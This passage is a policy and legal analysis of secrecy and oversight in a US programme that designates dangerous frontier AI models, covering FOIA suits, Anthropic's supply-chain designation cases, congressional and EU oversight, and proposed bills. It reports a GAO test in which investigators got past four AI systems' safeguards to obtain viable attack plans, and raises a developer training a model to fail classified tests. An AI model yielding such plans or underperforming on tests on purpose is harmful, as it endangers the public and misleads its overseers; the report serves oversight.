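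These inconsistencies may not be enough to win the case. Courts in Washington give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of a national security risk and usually accept it if it is logical or plausible. They also distinguish an official disclosure from a remark to a reporter, particularly an anonymous remark. A judge who finds the explanation too vague can demand a more detailed one or privately read the records, which are only 60 pages long.

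Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Delay favours the government, because the names of one model's partners matter less with each new release. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit restated the test for Exemption 1 in a case about requests from January 2020. If Protect Democracy's case took as long, it would end in 2031.

### Anthropic in two courts

Anthropic could challenge its supply-chain designation within weeks because the government had announced it. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

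On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal determination on March 3. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all the company's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in defence work.

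The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: designation set aside | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

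Both laws allow some secrecy. Under the defence law, the Pentagon can limit what it reveals about its reasons if it decides that disclosure would be a greater risk to national security than secrecy, and the law then restricts review by the courts. FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an agency acts, but the agency can act first in an urgent case, and Hegseth determined that Anthropic's case was urgent. The notice can also leave out reasons if disclosing them would endanger national security. If the supplier sues, the government can show classified evidence to the judges without showing it to the supplier, who might lose without ever learning why. The main reasons in Anthropic's case did become public, so lawyers and journalists could argue about them.

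In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the defence law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that a company enforcing its contract in good faith is not an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She granted a permanent injunction.

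The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation overseas. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

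Some of this evidence was thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges therefore deferred heavily to the Pentagon's prediction of what a supplier might do, even though the supplier was in court to contest it.

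The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and by giving the company a chance to respond. On free speech, it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views, whereas Lin had seen retaliation in the same dispute a month earlier.

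Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

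By November 13 Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the FASCSA designation remained in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the designation as binding despite the California injunction.

Anthropic lost in Washington even though it had a written determination, reasons it could challenge and a statute specifying where to sue. The developer of a covered frontier model might not have these advantages. Trump's order on frontier models creates no right to sue, so a developer might try the general law on agency decisions. Courts usually review a decision under that law only if it has legal consequences, and the government would argue that a designation in a voluntary programme has none. The developer would also have to tell a court that the government considers its unreleased model dangerous,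 though it could ask the judge to seal that part of the case.

A company that wanted to be a trusted partner would find it even harder to sue, because it might not know that officials had considered it, and the criteria are unpublished.

### What Congress can demand

Protect Democracy says in its complaint that Congress has not seen the framework either. Section 3 of Trump's order lists the officials the NSA director must consult about the threshold, and none of them works for Congress. By contrast, both supply-chain laws require the Pentagon to notify congressional committees when it excludes a supplier.

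A more general law may help, because it requires intelligence agencies, including the NSA, to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. It is debatable whether that duty covers tests of an American company's product. The committees could ask anyway, but they might receive the answer in a classified briefing and be unable to repeat it.

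FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so the exemptions in Protect Democracy's case do not stop Congress from getting the records. But the executive branch applies this rule only to committees acting through their chairs, and treats individual members much like other requesters. Republicans chair the committees until January. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision to block the framework's release "disappointing", but she couldn't compel anyone to produce it. Officials could also ignore the letters from Budd and Khanna about CAISI's reports.

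Congress can investigate AI models without the executive branch's help, through GAO. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, GAO's investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 by seeking help with either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems' safeguards intervened at first, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

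GAO published its conclusions in November but withheld the prompts and methods, and it didn't link its detailed findings to specific systems. It agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials to compare the systems. The audit is still a useful precedent, because it gave Congress a source of evidence about dangerous abilities other than the developers and the NSA. Congress can't use it to judge whether the NSA applies its threshold fairly, because that would require access to the classified scores.

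Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, so from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. On election night, Senator Ed Markey predicted a large number of subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, says one of its first hearings will examine the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

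The covered-model programme will have to compete with other subjects for the committees' attention. Lau and colleagues list what Democrats have promised to investigate, including AI companies, surveillance, data centres, chip exports and the White House's ties to industry. An investigation of those ties could easily include the choice of trusted partners, but the list doesn't include the framework by name. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset is likely to take up much of the committees' time.

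It is also unclear which committee would lead. The programme involves the NSA, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce and several White House offices, and these answer to different committees. A single panel on AI would solve this problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker of the House, had not ruled one out as of October, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A new cross-party AI caucus in the House plans to help respond when AI systems malfunction, but as an informal group it can't issue subpoenas.

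The White House can resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, and the resulting lawsuit may outlast the Congress that started it. In 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, but he did not testify until 2021. Congress can get leverage more quickly through its control of funding and the renewal of expiring laws. When the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the 2015 law's protections. Legislators could insist on reading the clearinghouse's terms before agreeing to a long renewal. They have less leverage over the framework, which doesn't obviously depend on that law.

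### Who reads the EU's closed entries?

The EU has assigned regulators to check its closed register entries. The AI Act requires each country to have its data protection authority, or a similarly independent body, supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and border control. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same for the EU's own institutions and agencies, such as Frontex, the border agency.

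Suppose a traveller thinks the border agency's scoring tool gave her an unfair score. She can't look the tool up, but she can complain to the supervising authority, whose staff can read the closed entry and then demand the technical documents. If the agency used the score to make a decision that seriously affected her, she may also be entitled to an explanation of the score's role, although EU or national law can restrict that right.

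The Act protects secrets during such an inspection. If the border agency developed the tool itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them. If disclosing confidential information could harm public or national security, a supervisor must first consult the authority that supplied it. The traveller might therefore learn that the supervisor had found a problem but not what it was.

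For an ordinary citizen, this is a better arrangement than FOIA. The traveller doesn't need a lawyer or several years, and the supervisor can see the documents without persuading a judge. Its main weakness is that the sparse closed entries give the supervisor little idea where to look. A busy supervisor may wait for complaints, which people rarely make about a tool they have never heard of.

The system is also untested, because the high-risk duties have not begun and several countries set up their authorities late. The Act doesn't cover tools used exclusively for national security, so any check on those has to come from national courts, parliaments or intelligence watchdogs.

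## How could more be published without exposing the tests?

Several critics of the covered-model programme accept that its test items should stay secret, but they want the government to disclose other information about the programme, such as the rules, the designations or the reasons for them. California has already enacted a modest version of this for reports of AI incidents.

### Publish the rules and keep the questions secret

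On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The signatories include the consumer group Public Citizen as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, describes as conservative-leaning.

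The groups did not ask for test scores, a list of covered models or the names of the trusted partners. If Trump agreed to the whole request, a start-up could read the terms before deciding whether to submit a model. Congress could also see how the current arrangement works while it writes a law, which was one of the groups' main arguments. But outsiders still could not tell whether officials had followed the rules in a particular case. The phrase "operational details" is also vague and could include how officials store unreleased models, which they would have good reason to withhold.

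The criteria could describe a covered model's abilities in words, as OpenAI does for its own top level of cyber capability. The procedure could state how many times officials run the test, what they do with a borderline score, and when they retest a model. None of this would reveal a test item. Hickok notes that agencies that approve drugs or vehicles also tend to invite public comments on their rules.

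The main difficulty is that criteria general enough to publish safely may be too vague to constrain officials. If the criteria defined a covered model as one that can "attack well-defended networks", officials could justify almost any decision about a borderline model. More precise criteria would constrain them better, but would go out of date sooner and reveal more about what the NSA measures. A published procedure has less of this problem. If it required a second test for borderline scores, for example, an auditor could later check whether officials had run one.

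The choice of trusted partners needs criteria too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. An invented example is "operates an electricity network that serves at least a million people". A power company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to choose a political ally that did not. Attackers would learn little, because such criteria might describe dozens of companies. But if 200 organisations qualified and the government chose 20, officials could still easily show favouritism unless they also published how they chose among the 200.

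### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, contains versions of most of the proposed designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four other members. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside assessors. Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported in August.

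The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their duties increase with their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, have a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department |
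| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

The under secretary would publish a list of the large developers that had registered, so outsiders could see both the criteria and most of the companies that met them. This is possible because the thresholds measure computing power and money instead of hacking ability. But a model trained with less computing power would escape the bill, however dangerous it was. The under secretary could raise the threshold but could not lower it to keep up with better training methods.

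The bill would create a second, more open system and leave the NSA's classified benchmark in place. It would not require the agency to publish anything.

The bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on the day of its introduction and nothing since. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. She released a summary of the new version on November 19 but had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so she will have to introduce it again in January. The details here come from the July text.

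### Naming a model later

Under the bill, a developer must publish a report on a new model by the day of its release, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. If the model's first users must keep it confidential for security reasons, the developer can wait to publish until it first offers the model without that condition, as long as it sends the report to the under secretary in the meantime.

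Officials could apply the same rule to designations by naming a covered model, and perhaps its trusted partners, on the day the model becomes publicly available. For GPT-5.6, the delay would have been 13 days.

A rule like this has a large gap, because the report on a model offered only to vetted partners could stay unpublished forever. A time limit of, say, six months would close the gap, though officials might need to extend it for a model that was still unusually dangerous. A late announcement also can't repair the harm an unfair designation has already done. A company that lost six weeks of sales because officials treated its rival more leniently would find out only after the rival had won the customers. But it could complain before its next release, and officials who knew the names would come out might be more careful.

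### An unclassified summary

Officials could also write a short public summary each time they complete a classified assessment. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach when the commerce secretary issues an emergency order against a model. The secretary must send Congress the order and the reasons for it within three days, in unclassified form as far as practicable, and can put the rest in a classified annex.

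Developers could remove trade secrets, security details and other sensitive information from the reports they publish. They would have to describe what kind of information they had removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and give the under secretary a complete copy. The description would help readers more than an unexplained redaction. For example, someone who reads "we removed two paragraphs on an unfixed flaw in hospital software" can tell that the gap is probably temporary.

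CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that government testers can describe a model's abilities without publishing their private test questions. Making such summaries trustworthy is harder, because the people who choose what goes into them can make a model look safer or more dangerous than the full assessment does, and readers can't see the full assessment to compare.

The bill partly addresses this for the reports that licensed assessors write about very large developers. If a state attorney general who has joined the scheme thinks a company has removed too much from a report, they can ask for a review, and the under secretary must decide within 30 days. Journalists, researchers and competitors cannot ask for one. The bill also exempts the assessors' reports from FOIA, so a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's could not force the department to release them.

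### Who could check the full version?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint as assessors some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

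Under this plan, the public would see no more of the test than it does now, but would know that a second group of experts had examined it. The weakness is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at noticing that a developer had manipulated a score, but would find it more awkward to report that the NSA director had set the threshold badly or favoured one company.

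The FRONTIER Act's assessors have the opposite problem, because the developers they assess would hire them. To keep them honest, the bill requires them to disclose their funding. The under secretary must also revoke an assessor's licence if it loses its independence or approves a developer whose models turn out to be inadequately protected.

An inspector general or GAO might be better suited to investigate favouritism, since neither sells research to the department or services to the companies. GAO's audits of the chemical-plant tiers found serious errors without revealing any plant's tier. The bill would have GAO report every year on the market for outside assessors, but it doesn't task GAO or an inspector general with checking the NSA's designations.

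Any check before a decision also takes time. An assessor who needed ten days would use up a third of the government's 30 days with a covered model. Auditors could instead examine a sample of past decisions each year, which would not delay any release, but their findings would come too late for the models in the sample.

### Reasons and an appeal

The FRONTIER Act is most detailed about a decision more drastic than a designation, which is suspending or restricting a model. The commerce secretary could do this if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The order would have to name the model, describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions.

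A developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Officials, including the president, could not use any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

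If officials had imposed the June controls on Anthropic through a provisional order under the bill instead of an export-control letter, the company would have received a written explanation, and Congress would have had a copy within three days. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the hearing could have taken until day 40. A court generally could not have intervened before a final order. The bill also requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might have received no official notice.

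Giving the same rights to every developer of a covered frontier model would be risky, because a company that received all the information behind a designation on appeal might see the classified tasks and train its next model to fail them. Officials could instead tell the company its model's score and the types of attack at which the model did well, while a cleared assessor checked the tasks on the company's behalf, though the company would have to trust that assessor. A 40-day appeal would also last longer than the government's 30 days of access, so a developer who suspected a mistake might prefer a quick second test.

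### California's anonymous summaries

SB 53, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to The National Law Review, developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

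The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), state officials can share the reports with the legislature, governor, federal government and relevant state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The public gets a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

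No report exists yet. The State of California's official tracker page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists nothing as filed and gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. Nobody can yet judge whether the summaries will contain useful detail or only a few totals.

CalMatters (2025) points out that anonymous summaries will not identify the models behind the incidents. If the first summary reports 12 incidents, they could have happened at 12 companies or all at one, which would call for very different responses. The office could add the number of companies involved and the highest number of incidents at any one of them. But there are few frontier developers, and some have already described their incidents in public, so readers might be able to match the figures to a company.

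The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal summary from January 2028. Its July text could have stopped California from enforcing its own reporting requirement, but Trahan's new version would leave stricter state laws in force.

Neither law would provide a count of covered frontier models, but the same method could produce one. The NSA could publish a total every quarter, much as bank regulators do for problem banks, but the names of the models would be much easier to guess than those of the banks.

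### A public notice about Heron

Suppose that Heron, the invented model from earlier, reaches the government on April 1, the trusted partners on May 1 and the public on June 15, and that the NSA director designates it on April 20. The table shows what a notice might look like under three of the designs.

| Design and date | Text of the notice | What an adversary learns | What a hospital's security team learns |
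|---|---|---|---|
| Count, July 1 | "From April to June we tested five models and designated two. Twenty organisations had early access." | How quickly models are passing the threshold, and probably which two did | The danger is growing, but there is nothing specific to do |
| Delayed name, June 15 | "We designated Heron on April 20. Trusted partners have had access since May 1." | The government's test confirms an ability that anyone can now try out | Which new product to worry about, but with no time to prepare |
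| Unclassified summary, June 8 | "A model due for release this month can take over a small network if it starts with one stolen password. It usually failed where staff watched for intruders. Install missing updates and require a second login step." | Roughly what the model can do, a week early, but none of the test items | What to fix first, and that it has about a week |

The summary would help the hospital most, even though it doesn't name Heron. The security team would do the same work whichever company had made the model. The main risk of publishing the summary is that an adversary would know a week early that somebody had a model worth stealing. Officials could reduce this risk by waiting until the developer had announced its launch date.

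The delayed name is more useful than the count to anyone checking for favouritism. If a rival model did better than Heron on public hacking tests but never appeared on the list, journalists and congressional committees could ask why. The count shows how selective the NSA is, but it wouldn't reveal such an omission.

If officials published all three notices, an adversary could combine them and work out by mid-June that Heron was the model in the summary. It might also infer that the NSA tests attacks on networks with and without people watching, but that is a fairly obvious thing to test, and developers already publish similar findings about their own models. A breakdown of Heron's results by type of attack would reveal far more, and the hospital wouldn't need that breakdown to install its updates.
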